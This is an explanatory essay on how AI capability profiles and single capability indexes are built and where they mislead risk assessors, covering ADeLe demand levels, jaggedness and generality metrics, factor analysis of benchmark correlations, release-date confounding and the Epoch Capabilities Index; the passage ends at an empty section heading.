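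GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each, and met to settle large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. All five people were members of the research team, so this doesn't establish that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

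To find a model's level on an axis, the researchers run it on all the questions. For each level of difficulty on that axis, they then keep only the questions in which no other demand is higher. Otherwise the model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic in it. They plot the success rate against difficulty and fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

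Here p(d) is the chance of success at difficulty d, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The model's level is a, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. (In practice they estimate a from the area under the curve, which is usually equivalent.)

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has a level of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that copying the 699 hardest questions 500 times and adding the copies to the test would lower the model's score to below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the level either. This helps an assessor who wants to write a limit into a policy and apply it for several years.

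### One model and one question

Zhou and colleagues give the levels of R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small DeepSeek model, so it can be compared with a typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The margin on an axis is the model's level minus the level the question demands.

| Axis | Model's level | Question's demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
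| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

The smallest margin is 2.5 and the other demands are low, so the model should succeed, and it answers 90.5% of GSM8K questions correctly. If its quantitative level were 3, the margin would still be 1 and the score would hardly change. If its level were 1, the margin would be −1 and the model would fail most of the questions.

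The hard questions in OlymMATH, a set of mathematical olympiad problems, have demands of about 4 and sometimes 5, which leaves the model with margins close to zero on several axes at once. It gets only 13.3% right, whereas its smallest margin alone would suggest a success rate nearer 50%. A level on one axis assumes that the other demands are lower, so a model near its limit on three axes has three ways to fail. If it had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the three demands, it would meet all of them 12.5% of the time. An assessor who uses the smallest margin for a joint pathway should therefore expect to overestimate the success rate of a system with several margins close to zero.

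The profile also explains results that otherwise look contradictory. The same model scores 59.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA is difficult because it also requires knowledge of natural and applied science. Treating all four benchmarks as tests of reasoning alone would give this model reasoning scores ranging from 13.3% to 90.5%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that AI can reason "but only to a point".

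A success rate of 50% is a convention, and it is wrong for some harms. A model that has to get ten steps right, with a 50% chance at each and no second attempts, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. But someone who can check the result and try again needs much less than 50%. At 5% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. The assessor has to choose a success rate for each pathway and read off the curve the difficulty at which the system achieves it.

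### How well the profiles predict results

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of the questions right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict, from a question's 19 ratings, whether the model would get it right.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program rated success as more likely on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting from the model's average score also gives 0.5, because every question then gets the same chance of success.

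For new questions from familiar tasks, the method using ADeLe's ratings averaged 0.84. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on the text of the questions, did equally well but took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the ADeLe method. The ADeLe method did better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. When the researchers held back entire tasks, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the Llama model and 0.74 for a program that used only a numerical summary of the words. When they held back entire benchmarks, its average fell to 0.75 and the other two fell much further.

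Risk assessors mostly care about unfamiliar tasks, so the relevant figure is 0.75, which means the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Even this figure may be optimistic. First, none of the 20 benchmarks tests hacking or persuasion. Second, assessors will usually be looking at reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the drop on new benchmarks was mainly in these models. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for them and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest.

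The profiles give some evidence that abilities can change separately. A model's levels on the knowledge axes depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models, even small ones, had higher levels in logical and quantitative reasoning and in understanding other minds. The DeepSeek model from the worked example got 69.8% of all the questions right and Llama-3.1-405B 68.3%, so an average score would rank them about equal. But the DeepSeek model is a small reasoning model, and Llama is a very large non-reasoning model. If they follow the general pattern, Llama knows more and the DeepSeek model reasons better.

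This doesn't settle how many separate abilities there are. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as different if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two rise together in existing models. They argue that reasoning axes might not have distinguished models very well until 2024, but a list without them would have missed the change when reasoning models arrived. They also show that most pairs of demands correlate only weakly or moderately across questions. The models' ability levels could still rise and fall together, and 15 models from three families are too few to tell.

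The two versions of the paper also differ on how many axes are needed for prediction. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues said that as few as six gave comparably high accuracy. In *Nature*, they say that no subset they tried comes close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

### Measuring how even a profile is

An assessor may also want to know how even a system's abilities are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. Let ψ(h) be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is the inverse of its spread:

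capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1/S

A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero, which means it has perfect generality. A system that fails some easy tasks and solves some very hard ones has a large spread. The three invented systems below have the same capability.

| System | Success at difficulty 0 to 5 | Success at difficulty 5 to 10 | Capability | Spread |
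|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 90% | 10% | 5 | 2.2 |
| Z | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Z is the system to worry about because it solves half of the hardest tasks, and those may include a dangerous one. X is predictable because it can't solve any task above difficulty 5. A single measure of capability is therefore a more reliable guide to what a system can't do when generality is high. If generality is low, the assessor has to look at the tasks one by one, because the metric doesn't show *which* hard tasks the system can solve. The result also depends on the difficulty ranking. Tasks that people find hard may be easy for a machine, and such a machine will look uneven if the ranking is based on human difficulty.

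Morris and colleagues measure unevenness directly against people. They express each result in human standard deviations, as in the Gemini 2.5 Pro example, and limit extreme values:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

The model's score on test i is xᵢ, the human average and standard deviation are μᵢ and σᵢ, and C is a limit such as 3. Their *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of these values across N tests:

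J = √((1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²)

With two tests, J is half the gap between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47, which gives 0.91. The newer model is stronger and more even on these tests, mostly because its visual reasoning improved. Morris and colleagues offer this example to illustrate the method and don't claim that two tests are enough.

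A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of zero, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse, so a J of zero doesn't mean that a model is at the human level. Morris and colleagues propose tracking how J changes from one model to the next, because a sudden rise would suggest that some ability is improving faster than the others.

J depends heavily on which people set the baseline. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from experts, while the visual baseline is a more general human average. Ordinary adults would do much worse on the mathematics. If comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with them raised its mathematics score to the limit of 3, its J would be 2.0.

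The limit is also a problem for risk assessment. It stops one extraordinary result from dominating the index, but it gives a model ten standard deviations above human experts in hacking the same value as a model three above. An assessor needs to see that difference, so dangerous capabilities should keep their unlimited values. J also doesn't depend on which ability is the peak. If Q's invented scores were swapped, with the 95 in reasoning and the 60 in cyber, the same formula would give the same result, even though most of what made Q worrying would be gone.

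### Where profiles go wrong

*Overlapping axes.* If two axes mostly measure the same ability, any average counts it twice. In ADeLe, the demand for abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other demands, in the areas of critical thinking and logical reasoning. Overlap also makes dominance harder to detect, because measurement error can put the weaker system ahead on at least one axis. Suppose five axes all measure the same ability with independent errors, and one system's true lead equals the standard error of the difference on each axis. The better system then has an 84% chance of leading on any one axis but only a 42% chance of leading on all five, so the two systems will usually look incomparable when they aren't.

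Zhou and colleagues checked whether 20 benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. By their criteria, a good benchmark has questions at a wide range of levels on the abilities it is meant to test and places low demands on all others. None of the 20 met both criteria. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, depended on whether a model could find the right information in a long text. A Chinese civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning depended more on knowledge. A cyber benchmark could easily have the same problem. If most of its difficulty lies in reading long files, a model that is better at reading them will appear to be better at hacking.

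People and models can also fail the same test for different reasons. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The 11 people in the comparison did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was remembering those moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score in one setting rose from 0.63 with images alone to 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information about the game. A low score on the image version would therefore be weak evidence about GPT-5's ability to keep track of a situation described in words.

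ADeLe has too few questions to measure some abilities precisely. Of its more than 16,000 questions, only about 300 bear on a model's level at understanding other minds, and these are spread over several levels of difficulty. If 25 questions are at one level and the model gets half of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. The shortage of hard questions is worse for risk assessment. Zhou and colleagues say that there are very few good questions at level 5 and above, and that the best models' success rates there are still well above zero. They report some levels above 5 by extending the curve of success rate against difficulty beyond the data. The strongest model they tested dates from December 2024, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since. Someone has to write harder questions before those models can be measured.

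A test may not give a system the conditions it needs to show what it can do. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 with its reasoning effort set to low, so its levels are probably underestimates. In the pattern puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used, scores depended on the answer format. When the models chose from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right and GPT-5 got 54%. When they had to write out the answers to the same puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. More reasoning doesn't always help, as the models that could switch it off did better without it on the multiple-choice version. Scores can also vary widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy image version of the box game, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

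To measure a capability, an assessor should test the system repeatedly in several formats and settings, and judge the capability by the best setting a determined user could find. The best of many noisy results will be somewhat too high, but a fresh run in that setting can correct this.

Refusals need to be counted separately from failures. Zhou and colleagues dropped 0.9% of their questions because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, sometimes because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the question. Losing so few questions hardly matters in a test of general ability. In a test of weapons knowledge, however, filters could remove many of the most important questions, and the model being tested could refuse many of the rest. An assessor who scores those refusals as failures will give a low score to a model that may be highly capable.

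## Testing how many dimensions the scores have

An assessor who has tested many models on several axes can put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that score high on one test mostly score high on the others, one number per model may be enough to summarise the table. Statisticians have standard methods for checking this, which a small invented table can illustrate.

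| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 70 |

### Correlations and principal components

The first step is to *standardise* each column using the average and standard deviation of the models in the table, where Morris and colleagues used those of humans. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here it is 0.91 for coding and mathematics, 0.50 for coding and persuasion, and 0.45 for mathematics and persuasion. Many studies use rank correlation, which replaces the scores with ranks and so depends only on the order of the models.

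All three correlations are positive. In 1904, Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's scores on very different mental tests, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The first component uses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible between models, provided the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component does the same with the variation left over from the earlier ones. The variance of each component is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, because each standardised test has a variance of 1. In the invented table they are 2.27, 0.64 and 0.09, so the first component accounts for 2.27/3, or 76%, of the variation.

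That 76% is an average over the three tests. The component accounts for 90% of the variation in coding, 87% in mathematics and only 50% in persuasion. For an assessor worried about manipulation, the persuasion figure is more relevant than the average.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share is easy to calculate by hand. The first component then gives each of the K tests a weight of 1/√K, and its variance is 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance K gives

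share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79 and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n, which is 81% for 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79. The average correlation nearly determines the share, so Zhu's two figures are not separate evidence for a general factor. Shorter lists of tests also give higher shares at the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 54% for 12 tests and 62.5% for four.

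Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share of variance for human test batteries, so 80% is high. But a component that explains 80% of the variance in a test still leaves a residual standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, times the test's own. Suppose models' scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predictions from the component will typically be off by about 9 points, compared with 20 for always guessing the average. If the errors are normally distributed, the predictions will be off by 18 points or more for about one model in twenty.

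### Factor analysis

Principal components include everything that makes scores vary, even peculiarities of one test such as wrong answer keys or an odd format. *Factor analysis* tries to separate what tests share from what is specific to each. It assumes that a model's standardised score on test j is

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + … + λ_jk f_k + e_j

The f's are the model's levels on k shared factors. Each λ is a *loading*, or how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e_j is the part specific to test j. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If twelve tests all correlated with each other at 0.79, each would have a loading of √0.79, or about 0.89, and the factor would explain 79% of the variance in each test's scores.

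Percentages from the two methods often have different denominators. A component's percentage is usually a share of the *total* variance, while factor analysts often report a share of the *common* variance, which leaves out the parts specific to each test. For example, when Zhu extracted three factors from the 12 benchmarks, the first explained 74.5% of the common variance but 65% of the total. If only one factor is extracted, it always explains 100% of the common variance, however poorly it explains the individual tests.

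The factors aren't unique either. Analysts can rotate them, redrawing the axes in the same space without changing how well the model fits, and many allow the rotated factors to correlate. Three factors that correlate at 0.7 can be described equally well as one general factor with three smaller ones beneath it. So if one study reports three factors and another reports a single dominant factor, their data may still be much the same.

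### Parallel analysis

A table of random numbers also has a largest component, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding which components are real. One common choice is *parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table, and find the value that the largest one exceeds in only 5% of tables. Do the same for the second largest, and so on.
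3. Keep the real components, in order, until one falls below the corresponding random value.

For Zhu's table of 96 models and 12 tests, the first two components had eigenvalues of 9.53 and 0.91, compared with random values of 1.79 and 1.57. Only the first eigenvalue exceeded its random value, so Zhu kept only the first component.

This result is easy to over-interpret, because parallel analysis can miss a capability that only one test measures. If 11 general tests all correlated with each other at 0.8 and a hacking test correlated with none of them, the eigenvalues would be 9 for the general tests' shared component, 1 for hacking and 0.2 for each of the ten remaining components. With 96 models, the hacking component would fall well short of the 1.57 needed to count as a dimension. Parallel analysis would therefore keep a single dimension with 75% of the variance, even though it would not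 help predict hacking scores.

Parallel analysis can't rule out a separate dangerous capability, for two reasons. First, a dimension measured by only one test can't have an eigenvalue above 1 if it is unrelated to the others, so it will never pass the threshold. Second, a large first component leaves little variance for the rest. In Zhu's data, the other 11 components had eigenvalues totalling 2.47, and the second component would have needed almost two-thirds of that to pass. An assessor who suspects a separate capability should include several tests of it and check how much of each test's variance the general factor leaves unexplained.

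The result also depends on the number of models. For n models and K tests, the largest eigenvalue from random data is roughly (1 + √(K/n))², which is about 1.8 for Zhu's table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models and 19 tests, which lowers the value to about 1.1. Weaker dimensions can exceed this lower threshold, and parallel analysis suggested five dimensions.

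### What the studies found

Kearns also describes two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they expected from such a small sample. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found one general factor, on which every test loaded heavily, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They had first tried a model with separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the source of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten axes, but couldn't get it to fit.

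Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used a measure that avoids a yes-or-no decision about each component. They calculate the effective number of axes from the eigenvalues:

effective axes = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here λ_i is an eigenvalue, not a loading. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance and K if all K components have equal shares. For the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, the reported result is 1.7. A result this close to 1 doesn't rule out an independent dimension, since the invented battery gets 1.75 even though its hacking test is completely independent.

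| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | Three factors, average correlation between tasks 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance and one smaller factor, average correlation 0.73 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Five factors, the largest with 72% of common variance, average rank correlation 0.64 |
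| Epoch AI | At least 5 for each pair of tests | 17 | Median rank correlation 0.79 within a category such as mathematics, 0.68 across categories |
| Krakauer | 22, in four periods | 4 | First component 92% in 2023 to early 2024, 80% in mid-2024, 64% afterwards |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 1.7 effective axes |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, first component 79.4% |

In these studies, the tests mostly correlate positively, and one dimension accounts for a large part of the variation. The studies differ in how many smaller dimensions they find, partly because they use different rules for keeping factors. Zhu cites another 2026 study, in which Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They used the older Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, together with a target for the total variance explained.

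Epoch AI's comparison is the simplest to interpret. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, scores on two mathematics tests should correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on a coding test. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is fairly small, although Epoch AI swaps the two figures in one passage of its analysis. Epoch AI takes the overall correlation as support for its single index.

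### Zhu's two tests

Zhu's study is the most useful example for a risk assessor because it tests whether one group of benchmarks measures something separate from the rest. The scores came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Eight of the 12 benchmarks cover subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. They include GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which models complete tasks on a computer's command line. An assessor could test a group of hacking benchmarks in the same way.

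The *structural test* checks for a separate economic factor. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data, and this hypothesis failed because parallel analysis supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded together on one of them. But two other benchmarks also loaded highly on that factor, and it correlated at 0.67 with another factor.

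The *predictive test* asks whether several factors are better than one index at predicting a benchmark that the analyst has held out:

1. Remove one benchmark from the table.
2. Summarise each model's other 11 scores in two ways, as a plain average and as levels on three factors.
3. Using four-fifths of the models, fit a rule that predicts the missing benchmark from each summary.
4. Measure the errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every model has had a turn.

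Zhu recalculated the factors in each round, so a model's own scores never influenced the weights used to predict it. The main results used ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. The three factors explained 81% and reduced the error to 0.43. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, and predictions also improved for seven of the other eight benchmarks.

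However, the result reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. Using the three factors raised the mean squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Both methods were somewhat less accurate than ridge regression when they used the plain average, and 96 models may be too few for them to learn from three inputs. The linear result is probably the better guide, but the advantage of using three factors isn't secure, because it depends on the choice of method.

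The advantage of three factors over a plain average may also come partly from near-duplicate benchmarks. When Zhu held out Terminal-Bench v2.1, the related Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the other 11. Three factors can give a related benchmark extra weight, which a plain average can't do. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

Zhu's two tests give different results because they use different standards. The structural test counts a second dimension only if it is larger than chance would produce in a table of unrelated scores, while the predictive test counts it if it reduces the prediction error. The size of that reduction matters more to an assessor than the number of dimensions. Reducing the error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations won't change many decisions, but the remaining error could, and only a direct test of the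 ability will reduce it much further.

Zhu's 74.5% for the first factor is less reliable than the 79.4% for the first component. The first factor's share rose to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores, and to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one version of each model. Zhu also notes that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction. Used alone, the factor explained only 11% of the variance in held-out economic benchmarks, far less than the plain average did.

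### Which models and which tests

The correlation between two tests depends on which models are included, as well as on the tests themselves. Sha and Zhao give an example with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the rank correlation between the two tests was about 0.5. Among 188 better-known models it was −0.64, so models that were better at one test tended to be worse at the other.

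Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size. Larger models tend to be better at both tests, so a sample with a wide range of sizes shows a positive correlation. The negative correlation among the 188 models remained after they adjusted for size, perhaps because developers trained those models for different purposes. Sha and Zhao also prove that if two tests have correlation ρ, no index that adds them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For ρ = −0.64, the limit is 0.42.

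The number of dimensions can also differ between weak and strong models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and examined 500 models at a time. The effective number of dimensions was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They think the strongest models vary in more ways because their developers had different priorities, such as reasoning or knowledge. These were open models tested on six older benchmarks, so the figures may not apply to today's frontier models. But a general factor estimated from thousands of weaker models could easily overstate how well one dimension describes the few models that matter for assessing catastrophic risk.

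Leaderboards also contain many near-copies, since anyone can adjust a published model slightly and submit the result. A hundred versions of one model add very little independent evidence. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing similar ones.

The choice of tests matters just as much, because a test that covers many subjects may still measure few dimensions. Sha and Zhao found only 1.1 effective axes in MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects from biology to economics, when they compared models by their subject scores. A model that does well in one subject does well in nearly all of them. When they compared models question by question, they found 6.8 axes, partly because noise in individual right-or-wrong answers inflates the measure. A battery of exams will therefore tend to look one-dimensional.

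The scale of the scores can change how many factors an analysis finds. Kearns found that the factor with 72% of the common variance was strongly related to model size, and argued that it was largely a stand-in for size. A second analysis by Kearns included size and also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of each test, where a few percentage points can represent a large difference in ability. It found three factors instead of one dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference.

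### The release-date problem

Release date can make AI scores on different tests correlate, just as age makes schoolchildren's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Each cell in the invented table below gives one model's chemistry score, then its persuasion score.

| Release year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
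|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, chemistry and persuasion scores are uncorrelated, so a model that is good at chemistry is no more likely than the others to be good at persuasion. Across all 12 models the correlation is 0.73, because the average scores on both rise by 20 points a year. Epoch AI found the same median correlation among real benchmarks. If 12 abilities all behaved like this, the first component would account for 75% of the variance even with no general ability.

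Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its METR time horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. But Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

To adjust for release date, analysts fit a trend line to each test and analyse how far each model is above or below it. This would remove all of the correlation in the invented table, but it removes only part of it in real data. Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, and the adjustment reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to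 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. Parallel analysis still supported one factor. Models that score above the trend for their release date in one subject therefore tend to do so in others.

Adjusting for release date removes some real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. It also fails to remove other factors that raise all scores together, such as model size. Developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on every test. When Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

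Krakauer compared only models released at about the same time, using four benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% in the first period (eight models) to 80% in the second (seven models) and 64% in the third (four models). He connects the fall with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and suggests that AI capability is becoming more varied. He calls the evidence for a second dimension in the last period descriptive, because parallel analysis can't work with four models and four benchmarks.

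The last period provides almost no evidence for or against the general factor. In Krakauer's simulations, random data for seven models and four tests had a first component of 64% or more in one table out of twenty. With the last period's four models, random data would reach 64% more often.

Krakauer puts more weight on an earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. He argues that release dates can't explain it because the models in a period came out within a few months of each other. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so a shared trend could have had more effect in the first. The samples are also tiny. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, the fall would correspond to a drop in that correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71, and a single correlation measured on seven models could easily change that much by chance.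 Krakauer may be right that models are diverging, but showing it would take many more models from each period.

Which correlation an assessor needs depends on the models being compared. For a rough comparison between a model and those of three years ago, the assessor needs the correlation between scores across all years, and a single number will work well. To decide whether a new model is more dangerous than a rival released the same month, the assessor needs the correlation among recent models of similar size, which will usually be lower. There may be only about a dozen such models with complete scores. With 12 models, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the assessor may be unable to tell whether one number is enough.

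## Building one index and reading what it leaves out

Even if scores on different tests mostly rise together, averaging each model's scores into one number can mislead, because models have often taken different tests. Once new models get nearly every question on a benchmark right, their scores are too close to distinguish them, so testers move on to harder benchmarks that older models would have failed completely. A model from 2020 with an average of 70% is probably much weaker than a model from 2026 with an average of 60%.

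The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

### From a capability to a score

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

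C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then gets a much higher score. ADeLe fits a similar curve for each of its axes, but here a single C_m has to predict the model's score on every benchmark.

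Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 on their scale. GPT-4's predicted score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. The table also includes an invented hard test for comparison.

| Test | Slope | Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1 | 0 | 83% | 93% |
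| Invented hard test | 3 | 2.5 | 6% | 61% |

The gap in capability is 1.05 units in both rows, but it corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 55 on the hard test. Real scores also vary by test. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems.

The basic formula runs from 0 to 100%, which is wrong for some tests. On an exam with four options per question, guessing alone gets 25%, so the curve has to start there.

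### Joining old and new tests

Overlapping results let us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model A has taken only an easy test, a new model C has taken only a hard test, and model B has taken both. For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1.

1. A gets 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Call this level 0.
2. B gets 88% on the easy test, which puts it at 2.
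3. B gets 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B, at 3.
4. C gets 73% on the hard test, which puts it one unit higher still, at 4.

C is therefore four units above A, but only B connects them. If B's developer had trained it specially for the hard test and B had scored 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would have fallen to 2. C would then have come out at 3, although nothing about C had changed.

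One specialised model distorts the index less when many models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They excluded models with three or fewer scores, then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values.

The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions or answers. The index therefore still depends on the choice of tests, as any weighted average does.

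### Pinning the scale

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index.

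Percentage differences between index values are therefore meaningless. In the paper, GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 46% higher than the 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the published scale, GPT-5 is only 15% higher. A model's value can also change after its release, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and new results can alter the estimated difficulty of old tests.

Two indexes built by the same method may not be comparable either. Anthropic has made its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on that organisation, Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the published ones because too few results connect its internal tests to the public data.

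The values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If two models have intervals this wide, a two-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. However, the two intervals alone aren't enough to work out how certain the lead is, because some errors affect both models equally. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version of the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

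### What one capability fails to predict

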